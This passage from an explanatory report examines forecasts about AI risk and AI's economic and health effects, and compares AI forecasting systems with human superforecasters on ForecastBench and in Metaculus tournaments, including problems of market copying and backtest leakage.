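The researchers illustrate the effect with a skeptic they call Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If the answer is yes, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% while Blake's barely moves, so the gap between them widens. If the answer is no, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4%. Since both think a no is more likely, they can expect their gap of almost 23 points to shrink by only about one point. Most of that expected narrowing comes from concerned people lowering their estimates after a no, rather than from skeptics raising theirs after a yes.

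Skeptics' low estimates also limited how much the answer to any question could be expected to change them. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Some widely discussed events had no informational value for the typical member of either group, including US economic growth averaging at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.

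The Forecasting Research Institute expects most of the questions to resolve in 2030, but the event in one of them may already have happened. In 2023, the median skeptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel math problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 10%. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems, including Navier–Stokes. If those proofs meet the question's criteria, both groups underestimated AI's abilities. But their conditional forecasts imply that this should hardly affect their disagreement about risk. The skeptics' median risk forecast was 0.12% if AI succeeded and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's was 20% if it succeeded and about 24% if it didn't.

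### Economic growth under rapid AI progress

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about AI's economic effects between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave an overall forecast for the US economy and separate forecasts conditional on the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The researchers checked whether each person's overall forecast was consistent with their conditional ones and asked people to fix contradictions.

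The table shows median forecasts of average annual growth over five-year periods.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected economic growth to stay within the range seen in US history. They also expected the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Only about half of that decline, or roughly 10 million jobs, would be due to AI.

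The researchers found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, rather than different speeds of progress. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and forecast growth of 2.5% overall and 3.5% under rapid progress. Treating their medians as averages gives a rough estimate of 2.3% growth in the other scenarios. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% would then add only 0.4 points to the overall growth forecast. The typical economist's range for growth under rapid progress was much wider, from 1% to 7%. Better forecasts of benchmark scores would therefore leave much of the economic disagreement unresolved.

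In June and July 2026, LEAP asked the same kind of question about health and happiness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. Many panelists doubted that new AI-discovered treatments would be the main reason for fewer deaths in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep existing treatments from reaching people. Forecasters expected global life satisfaction to barely change however fast AI improves.

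FRI also writes that experts think rapid AI progress would increase US life expectancy by almost 16 years by 2100, from 79 to 95. But the same experts expect it to reach 85 if progress is slow, so the difference between the scenarios is 10 years. Some of that difference may not be due to AI, because a world with rapid AI progress could also be richer or better governed for other reasons.

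## Using AI systems as the forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a leading language model, such as GPT or Claude, running inside a program that takes it through a research routine. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a July 2026 trial in which a system built by the company FutureSearch was asked how likely it is that Americans' rate of colds will halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, listed 212 sources and cost $8 to use. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%.

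### From question to probability

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. In July 2026 the top system came from the company Cassi AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it works in four steps:

1. It breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
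2. It retrieves current information and filters out whatever is irrelevant or old.
3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Developers often correct a system's forecasts based on its past errors. The usual method, Platt scaling, multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%, raise them all, or do both. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) found that this improved AI forecasters' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

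The choice of language model has affected accuracy most. The review estimates that a good research program adds about as much accuracy as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In a fall 2025 tournament, prizewinning programs called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with seven for the others. But the hours developers spent on a program hardly predicted its score.

### AI forecasters against the best people

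Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as stock prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 FRI announced that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. FRI said the results probably meant that AI had matched superforecasters, but did not show that it was better.

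In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions only once, in July 2024, so newer AI systems were competing against an old human score. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to how they normally forecast. In an earlier article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment said that many questions reward access to data more than judgment, and quoted a forecaster who pointed out that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by chance.

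Another objection was that AI systems might be copying market prices. On questions taken from markets, ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price, and forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price shown. It was 70.9 on FRI's scale, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so copying can't explain Cassi's result.

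Most of the other systems would have done better by copying the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. FRI's simple models, which have no search tools, scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it. A new question about AI often has no market, so an organizer can't assume that an AI forecaster will do as well on it as on ForecastBench.

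Metaculus offers a more current comparison with humans. In each of its tournaments, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the AI forecasters, or "bots", which can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
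|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These are log scores multiplied by 100. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest difference, so the tournament provides almost no evidence that either side was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually, down from nine in the spring.

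These results weaken Good Judgment's case. In July it cited Metaculus's statement that the professionals had led every tournament "by a large margin", but the statement covered only the four tournaments held up to mid-2025. The results also partly address the complaint about an old human score, because these professionals were forecasting in 2026.

The tournaments score each forecast at a single moment, so they don't reward updating. The Metaculus Cup rewards updating because entrants earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth. On September 5, 2026, an AI forecaster won the Cup for the first time, and other AI forecasters came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, according to the Hindustan Times.

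The Cup has only about 50 questions, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, compares the Cup's results to exhibition matches. Nobody has yet tested current AI systems against a team of superforecasters who discuss the questions and keep updating their forecasts. FRI announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which will at least replace the 2024 scores.

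### Whether AI systems forecast AI progress better

People seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. FRI's straight-line projection from October 2025 was much closer, with parity in November 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup about two months before it was decided.

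There is no good evidence that AI systems would have done better on such questions. Metaculus's tournaments include questions about AI, but Metaculus divides its results by question format, and FRI divides its results into data questions and market questions. Neither benchmark's published results appear to include a separate score for AI questions. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) noted that both projects did little to analyze which kinds of questions language models get wrong.

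Breaking down the results of one tournament would not settle much, because each group has few questions. In spring 2026 the bots and professionals forecast the same 99 questions in 17 categories, or about six per category. The bots did better than the professionals on the 21 numerical questions, the usual format for forecasting benchmark scores, but Metaculus warns that this sample is too small to rely on.

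Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, including in their 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem.

One likely reason is that AI forecasters are especially good at using historical base rates, the method that has worked worst on AI. Telling the Future says their main advantage over people is that they have the speed and capacity to base almost every part of a forecast on these rates and detailed analysis. Some developers also tell them to expect little change. Metaculus, for example, tells its own bots in their standard prompt to lean toward the status quo because change is usually slow. This is sensible advice on most subjects, and an organizer could easily test whether removing it improves forecasts about AI.

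Two recent studies suggest that language models expect too little progress, though the evidence from both is weaker than it first appears. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scientific advances published after their training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted dates that were 9.5 months too late on average, and did no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date.

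However, the models predicted dates only for advances that had happened by March 2026. This left out advances that took longer than expected, which makes the forecasts look too late. The main test also gave the models no web search, which real AI forecasters rely on.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to AI progress. Five models predicted how 269 changes to machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction 82% of the time, and its forecasts accounted for about half the variation in results. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the model typically predicted an improvement of only 1.2 standard deviations. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes.

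But any forecaster with incomplete information will seem too cautious if someone picks out the largest results afterward, because those results are partly surprises. It is fairer to start from the forecasts and compare them with the results. The average ratio of actual to predicted change is the share of variation explained divided by the slope of the predictions against the results. For Claude Opus 5.5 this is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8, so the actual changes were on average about 20% smaller than it predicted. The other four models also overestimated the changes by this measure, so the study doesn't show that models are biased toward expecting little progress.

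An organizer might try to correct an AI forecaster by telling it to assume that AI will progress rapidly. FRI's experts told Astral Codex Ten that this doesn't work, because the model raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out the consequences. For example, someone who expects rapid progress might lower their forecast that anyone will publish a new record on a certain benchmark next year, because systems may soon solve the whole benchmark and companies may then stop reporting scores. The experts' view comes from a conversation rather than a published experiment, but it would be easy to test with pairs of questions like this one.

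The organizer could instead ask conditional questions, such as how likely an AI treaty is if AGI arrives by 2030. When FRI tested AI forecasters around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess how AI compared with an average smart person.

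FRI is working on a better test. One of its methods uses Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilization. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times. This shows the decision's effects, which nobody can observe directly for a law or an election.

### Running a tournament with AI forecasters

The clearest advantage of AI forecasters is their low cost. At LEAP's rates, a panel of 60 superforecasters costs at least $830 per question before prizes. Commissioning a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. An organizer can therefore ask hundreds of questions, repeat them every week, and try several wordings of each to see whether the answers change. AI could also screen hundreds of possible early indicators before human experts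 spend time on the best ones.

Many AI forecasters use the same few language models, so they are likely to share errors, and more forecasts don't necessarily add information. Adding weaker systems can also make the combined forecast worse. In summer 2026 the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, but Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Adding human panelists doesn't guarantee independent forecasts either, because top forecasters already use AI for research.

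Developers can also run an AI forecaster on old questions, give it only information from before the answer was known, and change the program until it does better. They can't do this with a human panel, because people can't forget what happened.

This kind of test, called a backtest, fails if later information leaks in. A search engine may return an article with the wrong date, or the model may have learned the answer in training. Telling the model to ignore what it has learned doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the answer.

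Even a little leakage can matter. In one backtest, a system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. Leaked answers to about 3% of the questions would be enough to produce that lead, assuming the system's error on those questions would otherwise have been average. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, although a leaked result doesn't always reveal the answer.

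Backtests on AI progress are also limited by the age of the model. A fair test on the 2022 MATH question needs a language model trained only on text from before the result, and such a model would be far weaker than current ones. Current models can be fairly tested only on questions that resolved after their training data ended, which leaves a short record. A safer approach is to enter AI forecasters in live tournaments alongside people and publish their scores on AI questions separately.

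People may still be needed to write the questions. Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench doesn't measure the work of deciding what to ask. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced AI systems can write their own questions. But someone still has to decide which answers would be useful and check that the resolution criteria measure what the organizer cares about.

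The case for human forecasters on very long-range questions rests mostly on opinion. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then ask it to forecast them. Researchers could then score long-range forecasts without waiting decades for the outcomes.
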